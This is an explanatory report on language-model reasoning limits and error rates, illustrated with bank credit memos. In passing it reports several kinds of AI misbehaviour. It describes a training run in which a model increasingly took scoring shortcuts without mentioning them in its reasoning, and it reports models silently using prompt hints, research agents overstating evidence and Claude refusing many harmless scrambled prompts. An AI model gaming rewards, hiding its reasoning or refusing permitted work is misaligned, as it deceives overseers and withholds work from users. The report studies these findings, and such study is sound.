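The objection about the boat was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases. They pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. The objection that models ran out of space is weaker. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and running out of space would produce an unfinished list, not an illegal move. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the models reached their output limits, and suggested that they cut their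 answers short because they wrongly estimated the space available.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found support for each side in a different puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, which removes the length problem, but it still broke down at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. On river crossings that have a solution, however, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

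For practical work, the most useful result of this dispute is probably that a model can write a program instead of working through every step itself. A 30-year mortgage with monthly payments has 360 rows in its repayment schedule, and each balance depends on the one before. A bank has little reason to let a model write out those rows from memory when a program can calculate them. Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning, whereas a bank needs a correct schedule.

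### The same tests on newer models

Changing a familiar problem still lowers accuracy, but less than it used to. In *MemoReason*, a study from the bank BNP Paribas and Sorbonne University, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions on each of 100 Wikipedia introductions to famous topics. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the logic intact. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of nine models, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78. Where the replacement changed the right answer, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on questions that required inference and by 7.2 points on arithmetic.

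Models rarely failed these questions by reciting the real-world answer, despite GPT-4's stray mentions of May and June. Only about 2% of Claude's wrong answers to the altered reasoning questions matched the original answer, so familiarity helps in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues could not identify. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, improved when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium but got worse from medium to high.

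This matters for lending because most borrowers are not famous. The study did not test company accounts, but a mid-sized packaging company's accounts resemble the invented documents more than the Wikipedia originals. In the three models for which the study plots the results, accuracy was also lower when about half the names and numbers were new than when all of them were new. New accounts from a well-known company also mix familiar names and numbers with new ones.

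A larger gap appears when a model answers without any reasoning mode. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

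None of the nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, used extended reasoning in that experiment, so the result applies mainly to quick answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 91% across both kinds, far better than the rest. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested reasoning models by scrambling the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways without changing their meaning. The leading commercial models mostly stayed accurate, except that Claude refused many of the scrambled prompts. All the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost accuracy.

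Scores on hard puzzles rose quickly in 2026. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models solved none of the 200 test puzzles in each benchmark in April 2026. By October, newer models solved between 44% and 68% of a sample of 50 extremely hard sudokus. In many of the failures, the model returned no answer because it hit its output limit or the connection failed. Most of the wrong grids that models did return broke a basic sudoku rule, so a few lines of code could have rejected them. In November, *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reported scores with hints of 74.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 66.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles written by people.

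### Open problems and unfamiliar games

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point. A year later, models were solving problems that, unlike the Olympiad's, had no known answers.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model found them for less than $2,000 each. In September another internal OpenAI model resolved one of the Millennium problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. Computational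 Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In November another proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Only three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt on the hypothesis that still improved a related result.

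These proofs settle much of the argument that began with Cheryl's birthday. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and stressed novelty because it separates reasoning from memory. Nobody had published a solution to these problems for a model to memorise. There is a dispute over how much of the Navier-Stokes method was new. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of an approach he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Even if he is right, the model had to complete a proof that no one had completed before.

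We cannot tell from a solved problem how often the model fails. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without success. The failure rate hardly matters in mathematics, because a checker can discard the failures. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that 60 independent attempts produce at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But a bank that asks for 60 credit memos and receives three good ones benefits only if it can identify those three.

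Models have also become good at unfamiliar tasks that involve no text to recall. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026. For November, it lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

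The highest scores depend on the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra, the September model, scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the other. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In two November articles, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and do not represent how open-ended the real world is.

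### Missing facts and unclear requests

Unlike a theorem, a request for a credit memo doesn't come with all the information needed to reach the right answer. Suppose the packaging company's largest customer gave notice in January, after the accounts closed. A model could read the accounts and reason perfectly, yet still be wrong about whether the company will repay. Better reasoning wouldn't supply the missing fact, although a good model might ask about recent changes.

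False premises do similar damage. If an analyst tells the model that bank debt is €12 million instead of €21 million, the memo will understate the company's debt even if every later step is valid. A reviewer who checks only whether the conclusions follow from the premises would miss the error and approve the memo.

Ideally a model would notice when it can't answer. Perez-Cruz and Shin complained that GPT-4 always gave an answer, even when none existed. Tighidet and colleagues tested for this problem by asking questions that the document did not answer. Their results were mixed. Models may guess more readily when the names are real, but the evidence for this was not statistically significant. Such a pattern would fit Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal to answer.

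An ambiguous instruction can produce two correct answers to different questions. Suppose the packaging company's loan agreement requires profit to cover interest at least five times, and an analyst asks the model whether the company complies. Operating profit covered interest only four times in 2025, which breaches the agreement. But some agreements count profit before depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines. If depreciation was €3 million, cover is 8.0 / 1.25 = 6.4, and the company complies. The model needs the definition, either from the agreement or from the analyst. If it picks one without flagging the choice, a reviewer who checks each step will find no error.

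### How errors compound

Long chains of reasoning are vulnerable because a mistake in one step can carry into later ones. If the steps are independent, each is right with probability p, and no errors are corrected, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 99% accuracy, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
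| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Some researchers have used this arithmetic to argue that language models must fail at long tasks. In a version Lawsen works through, a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has a success rate below 37% over 10,000 tokens. Lawsen objects that the argument assumes models can't recognise and adapt to their limits. The mathematical proofs are stronger evidence against the argument, since they are long and a single invalid step would invalidate them.

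Self-correction can reduce the effective error rate from 1% to 0.2% per step if a model repairs four out of five of its errors before they affect later steps. All 20 steps are then correct 96% of the time. A reasoning model can do this by recalculating a ratio or trying a second method, but only if the error is one it can detect. Recalculating will reveal a mistake in division, but it will keep giving the same wrong ratio if the debt figure in the prompt is wrong.

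Errors also aren't independent. Suppose a model misreads thousands as millions in one memo out of a hundred, gets every step of that memo wrong and makes no other mistakes. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and 99% of its memos are faultless. If errors were independent, the same accuracy would leave only 82% of 20-step memos faultless. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would help little with the bad memo if it misreads the units each time.

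The Apple experiments support neither a constant error rate nor reliable self-correction. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves on average, however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also tracked the solutions the model tried in its reasoning. On easy puzzles it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles it usually started with wrong solutions and corrected itself, and on the hardest it often stuck with an early mistake. Newer models probably recover more often than the models in these 2025 experiments. The 82% figure is an illustration of the risk, not a forecast for any particular model.

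### Can a reviewer rely on the written reasoning?

A reviewer can sometimes find a mistake by reading a reasoning model's written working instead of redoing the analysis. For example, o1-mini's working for the kiwi question shows it subtracting five small kiwis, so any reader can catch the error. A valid argument from verified facts is also useful, however the model arrived at it.

It is harder to tell whether the working is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. GPT-4 gave three correct, fluent and different explanations of Cheryl's birthday, but its response to the altered puzzle suggested that they did not come from real understanding. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models can sometimes answer school maths questions correctly even when researchers remove all the written reasoning. In those cases the model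 did not need the written steps, because it either did the calculation internally or remembered the answer from training.

Other studies have looked for reasoning that leaves something out. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt, and models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Similarly, if a bank's loan file included a note that the branch manager wanted the loan approved, a model's memo might lean towards approval but justify it entirely with sales growth.

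Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

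Reviewers may not see all of a model's reasoning. ARC Prize could not read the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra carried from one request to the next in its best runs. A credit officer who finds a bad step in the visible reasoning has good reason to send the memo back, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the memo is right. A bank could weaken that evidence further by training its drafting tool to produce reasoning that reviewers like.

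## How often current models are wrong

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, wrongly answers about 12% of the questions in a hard test of factual knowledge. In June, the best model in a test of junior financial analysts' work earned 58% of the marks. In October, 14% of chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Averaging these figures would not give a meaningful hallucination rate, because the tests use different tasks and definitions of error. Even the same answers to one test can give an error rate of 10% or 25%, depending on the calculation.

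### What to divide by

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. A second model also gets 10 wrong, but answers 80 correctly and declines 10.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 10 / 30 | 80 / 10 / 10 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 14% | 11% |
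| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 50% |

Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate as in the last row. By that measure, the second model looks twice as bad as the first, although it made no more errors and gave more correct answers. The measure helps predict what a model will do when it can't answer correctly, but an analyst deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate in the row above.

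When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. The newer model gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 1.8 more wrong ones. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests, and its *System Card* (2026) attributes it to the model abstaining less often. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The older model was the better choice for a bank that would rather have a blank than a wrong debt figure.

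### Short factual questions without search

These scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed to measure both a model's knowledge and its ability to detect gaps in that knowledge. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law and health. A program generated the questions from authoritative publications, and they were meant to require an expert's knowledge. The model has no search tool and is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

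A second language model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" is partly right, and "28.0" is wrong. A partly right answer neither earns nor loses a point.

Only three of the 36 models tested in November 2025 had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 answered about half of all questions wrongly. Models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 3,000-question version launched in October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly, and the remaining 9% were partly right or declined. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the gain since 2025 is probably larger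 than the difference in scores.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate works out at about 57%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest of any model, at about 4%. Carbon answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, because a higher share would have put its net score in the top three. If it answered half of them correctly, only about 2% of all its responses would be wrong. Fable 5.2 would then give 29 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but about 10 more wrong ones. On those figures, Fable 5.2 would be the better model if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Carbon would be better if a wrong answer does five times as much harm.

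A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, after two Gemini models. It can't store many expert-level facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

A score reported for one model may also include another model's answers. Fable declines some questions for safety reasons, mostly in science, and an older Claude model can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers scored these questions for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, which were used for roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

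Another widely used test, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), contains 1,000 questions that Google selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA after removing near-duplicates, rebalancing the topics and correcting the answer key. The answers are mostly dates, names, numbers and places. A model's score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions it gets right and the share of its attempted answers that are right. For the first model in the table above, these are 60% and 86%, which gives a score of 71. The second model would score 84.

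Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a research organisation's separate run of the test, reports only the share of questions answered correctly. At first Epoch AI gave the models only the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a best guess. Among the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

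When a model is told not to decline questions, it gives a wrong answer to almost every question it doesn't get right, so a score of 60% means an error rate of nearly 40%. The model might make far fewer errors if it could decline. One short instruction can make a cautious model guess whenever it doesn't know the answer. A bank's standing instructions may have a similar effect if they tell the model always to give a complete answer.

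None of these tests estimates how often a model is wrong about ordinary questions, because their designers chose questions that are hard for models. The original SimpleQA questions had to be difficult for GPT-4, and Google filtered part of the set again using newer models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started from questions that many users care about, with answers in Wikipedia, and kept only those that were still hard for models. A model that fails a tenth of such questions will fail far fewer of the questions people usually ask. FACTS also has separate tests of search, supplied documents and images, and averages all four into one score. Two models with the same average could have different weaknesses, so a bank that only wants summaries should look at the test with supplied documents.

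### Summaries and answers from supplied documents

A model can misreport facts even when it is given the document that contains them. Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard that tests for this. Models summarise articles from a private collection, and a detector called HHEM checks whether each summary is consistent with its article. Vectara later introduced a harder version to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

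*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara and several universities, found that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text they were given. It also examines the weaknesses of the detector HHEM, which matter most when errors are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 summaries, 30 contain an unsupported statement. A detector catches 24 of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the 970 good summaries, or 29. The reported hallucination rate is then 5.3% instead of 3%, and more than half of the 53 flagged summaries are good. If another model produced twice as many bad summaries, its reported rate would be 7.6%, only 1.4 times as high.

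Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests models on questions about long credit agreements, which set out a company's obligations to its lenders. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.19%, so it failed more than a quarter of the questions. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were within two points of it. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had stopped rising. If strong models from different developers all level off near 73%, some of the questions they miss may be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

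A test can also supply documents without checking whether the answer adds claims that aren't in them. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model judges each answer against a list of criteria, such as facts the answer must contain, without seeing the documents. If the credit memo gave every required figure correctly but also mentioned a fictional supermarket contract, this grading could easily miss the contract.

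### Long answers with citations

When an answer cites sources, a claim can be false, or true but missing from the cited source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, checked for both problems. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

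They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. An answer could have both. In one case, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, that error is outdated information rather than hallucination, but it would still misinform a reader.

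The broadcasters collected the answers in mid-2025, so the percentages don't describe the assistants of late 2026. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because AI assistants compete with them for readers and use their journalism. Still, the study is unusual because people opened the cited sources and compared them with the answers. The gap between 20% and 31% suggests that checking only the facts in an answer would miss many of the sourcing problems.

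Automated grading often doesn't check whether a cited source supports the claim. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, asks models to complete business projects using thousands of files and produce work that may include memos and board papers. For one part of the score, the judging models see the finished work but not the files it cites. They are told to check only that a citation is present, specific and well formed, so an invented reference in the right format could pass.

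Artificial Analysis has a stricter version of a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. Judges compare the finished legal work with the source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a bank should treat a credit memo, because one invented contract could change the lending decision.

### Chatbots on voting

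Tests of finished products measure the model together with its search tool, instructions and safeguards. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports one such test, in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

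Claude's result seems inconsistent with the factual tests, in which Claude models lead on accuracy. Voting rules vary by place and change between elections, so an answer that was correct when the model was trained may now be wrong. Anthropic pointed out that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

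Banks often access a model through a developer interface and build their own search and safeguards around it. The bank's tool may therefore have a high error rate even if the consumer product has a low one.

### Financial work

The most detailed public figures on analyst tasks come from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*. It has 927 questions, based mainly on the public filings of listed US companies, and Vals AI calculates its published scores from 450 that it keeps private. Each model tested can use a calculator, share prices, web search and the filings, and can work for up to two hours on each question. A jury of three language models decides whether each answer passes a list of checks.

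Some checks are "dealbreakers", which test for facts or numbers the answer must include. An answer that fails one gets no marks for the question. If an answer passes them all, the main score gives partial credit based on the other checks. A stricter score counts an answer only if it passes every check. Neither score gives credit for reporting that a crucial figure couldn't be found, so guessing carries no penalty.

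In June 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest partial-credit score, 57.86%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 56.31% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.92%. No model passed every check on more than 46% of questions. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company in the AI research tools market, reports that the top partial-credit score had risen to 60.60% by the end of August. These scores predate the models released in the autumn.

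The overall score conceals large differences between kinds of work. The table gives the best scores in June.

| Kind of work | Best scores |
|---|---|
| Summarising filings, extracting figures and simple calculations, comparing results with forecasts | Above 70% |
| Tracking changes in what companies disclose, explaining share price moves | Mid-60s |
| Adjusting reported profits, comparing a company's valuation with its peers' | 45–50% |
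| Building financial models, valuing companies from past takeovers | 23% or less |

The harder tasks require several filings, a chain of calculations and knowledge of conventions that the question doesn't explain, such as what to add back to an oil company's profit before comparing it with others. In a valuation task, Claude Opus 4.7 fetched the filings, worked through the calculations in 12 rounds and passed most of the checks. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 rounds and failed most of the checks because its numbers were close but outside the permitted margin.

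Testers choose how close a number has to be to count as correct. The second version of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* has tighter margins than v1.1, on which Claude Opus 4.7 had led with 64.37% in May. It also replaced the easy retrieval questions with harder work, so the lower scores in June reflect a harder test, not a decline in ability. The best strict score was 46%, but many of the other 54% of answers may have left out an observation that a good analyst would have included, rather than stated something false. An omission can cost a lender as much as a false statement, but a reviewer has to look for it differently.

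Complete research reports are harder to score because they have no single right answer. AllMind cites Deep FinResearch Bench, which rates the quality of whole reports on a four-point scale. Professional analysts averaged 2.84 and AI systems averaged 2.31. These quality scores can't be converted into an error rate.

### Faults in the tests

A model may have seen a test's questions during training, which is known as contamination. Its score then partly measures memory, and its error rate on the test will be lower than on new questions. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Keeping questions private reduces the risk. When Artificial Analysis launched the new version of AA-Omniscience, it compared 86 models on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that the two sets are similarly difficult, but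 it is weaker evidence against contamination because developers had had little time to train on the newly published questions. If scores on the public questions rise above those on the private questions over the next year, contamination will be the likely reason.

Answer keys also contain errors. Vals AI published a model's answer to a question about whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. American insurers must pay rebates if they spend too little of their premium income on medical care, with the minimum usually 80% or 85%. Centene as a whole spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, so according to the key it owed nothing in either year.

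The model gave the same two percentages and answered that Centene would owe nothing if judged as a single company. But it added that insurers calculate rebates state by state, and that a Centene subsidiary had paid $87.5 million to customers in Missouri in 2025. The jury failed the answer on both rebate checks and scored it 60%. Insurers do calculate rebates state by state, so the model's answer was arguably better than the answer key.

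Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. If 2% of the key is wrong, this hardly affects the score of a model that fails half the questions. But if a model is marked wrong on only 4% of the questions, up to half of its apparent errors could be mistakes in the key.

Automated graders add errors of their own. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. The grader only had to compare a short answer with a known one. Judging a valuation or a ten-page report is much harder, and agreement with human graders on dates and names is little evidence that a model can do it. Using several judges, as Vals AI does, helps only when the judges make different mistakes.

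Even a flawless test wouldn't show how often a model is wrong on a bank's own work. Finance Agent uses the filings of listed companies, which follow a standard format and may be in the models' training data. The packaging company's accounts might be a poor scan with handwritten notes, and *MemoReason* found that models do somewhat worse when names and numbers are unfamiliar. A bank can estimate its tool's error rate by having analysts check a random sample of memos against the original documents. If they find errors in 10 out of 100 memos, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%. If they find none, it could still be as high as 3%, because a tool with that error rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of producing 100 clean memos.

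## What automated checks catch and miss

A bank can learn how often its drafting tool is wrong by checking a random sample of memos, but this doesn't correct the errors in the rest. It can afford to run automated checks on every memo. It can make the model answer from documents and cite them, ask it the same question several times, have a second model check its answer, or check the figures with an ordinary program. These methods miss different errors, and some errors get past all of them.

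### Retrieval and citations

Grounding means basing a model's answer on supplied documents. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages and cites them. This prevents some errors, and the citations let a person or a program compare each claim with its source.

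Models do much worse when they answer from memory. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct.

But grounding can fail at every step. If an analyst asks for the packaging company's debt, the search may return the previous year's balance sheet, which shows €17 million. The model may misread the right page, or cite the accounts as the source for a supermarket contract that doesn't appear in them.

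Legal publishers were early to sell grounded tools, and in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that grounding cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly said that a source supported a statement. Each product hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The table shows how often each cause contributed to the hallucinated answers, some of which had several causes.

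| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. The citation was real and on topic, so only someone who read the decision would have found the error. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law but kept the sentences based on them. If so, readers would have no citation to help them check the claims most likely to be false.

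These results are now dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports on a newer test, in which AI tools matched or beat lawyers on the accuracy of legal research. That test had 200 questions on US law. According to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025), the market leaders did not take part, so the test can't show how much the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products have improved.

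More recent studies find that models now cite real, relevant pages but often misreport them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports from web research. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

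The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the language model that did the grading counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the model being graded may not have meant it to cover.

AI systems seem to make more mistakes when they combine documents than when they summarise one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents that pass information to one another. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences checked. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%. Many of the mistakes in these systems were missing or incomplete citations, not false statements. Still, a bank probably takes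 less risk when it asks an AI system about one set of accounts than when it asks the system to synthesise 40 documents.

A report can also overstate its evidence even when every source it cites is real. If three of a company's customers are ordering more and two are ordering less, a memo might conclude that demand is strong and cite the three that are ordering more. Those citations would all be accurate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For each main conclusion in a report, they had one agent search the cited documents for support and another search for evidence against it. A model then judged whether the conclusion was too strong. Depending on the set of questions, it judged 25% to 27% of conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 to be materially overstated, 45% to 54% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% by Gemini Deep Research.

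### Asking the same question ten times

If a model is making up an answer, it may make up a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
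2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose the bank asks for the packaging company's debt without supplying the accounts, and gets these ten answers.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| €12 million | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
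| €18 million | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| €21 million | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| €30 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 |

The ten answers, grouped by meaning, have an entropy of 1.28. It would be 0 if they all meant the same and 2.30 if they all meant something different. A bank could, for example, send every answer that scores above 0.5 to an analyst. Grouping by meaning matters because "€12m" and "twelve million euros" are the same answer. Without it, ten wordings of one correct answer would score 2.30.

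A high score doesn't always mean an error. If five answers put interest cover at 4.0 and five at 6.4 because the model sometimes adds back depreciation, the entropy is 0.69, although each figure is correct under its own definition. The flag is still useful, because the analyst needs to specify which definition to use.

Consistent errors are the main weakness. Suppose the bank does supply the accounts, but a poor scan makes 21 look like 12. The model answers "€12 million" ten times, the entropy is 0, and the wrong figure passes. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors stubborn hallucinations. In a test described in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, gave ten identical answers in about 12% of its hallucinations, so no entropy threshold could catch those errors.

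Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary hallucinations, which they call confabulations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that recur however the user words the question. NIST uses it for confident false content in general. A bank whose supplier promises to detect confabulations should ask which kind the supplier means. Rewording the question can correct some errors that repeating it would miss, but not those that recur under every wording.

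Long documents add another difficulty because a model builds on what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with those immediately after it. In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. Once a memo has mentioned the supermarket contract, the model may describe the contract's benefits with little variation. Asking about each claim separately, without showing the model the draft, is probably better, although a memo with 40 claims would then need 400 answers.

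### A second model as checker

Models are poor at finding their own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A model from another company might do better, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

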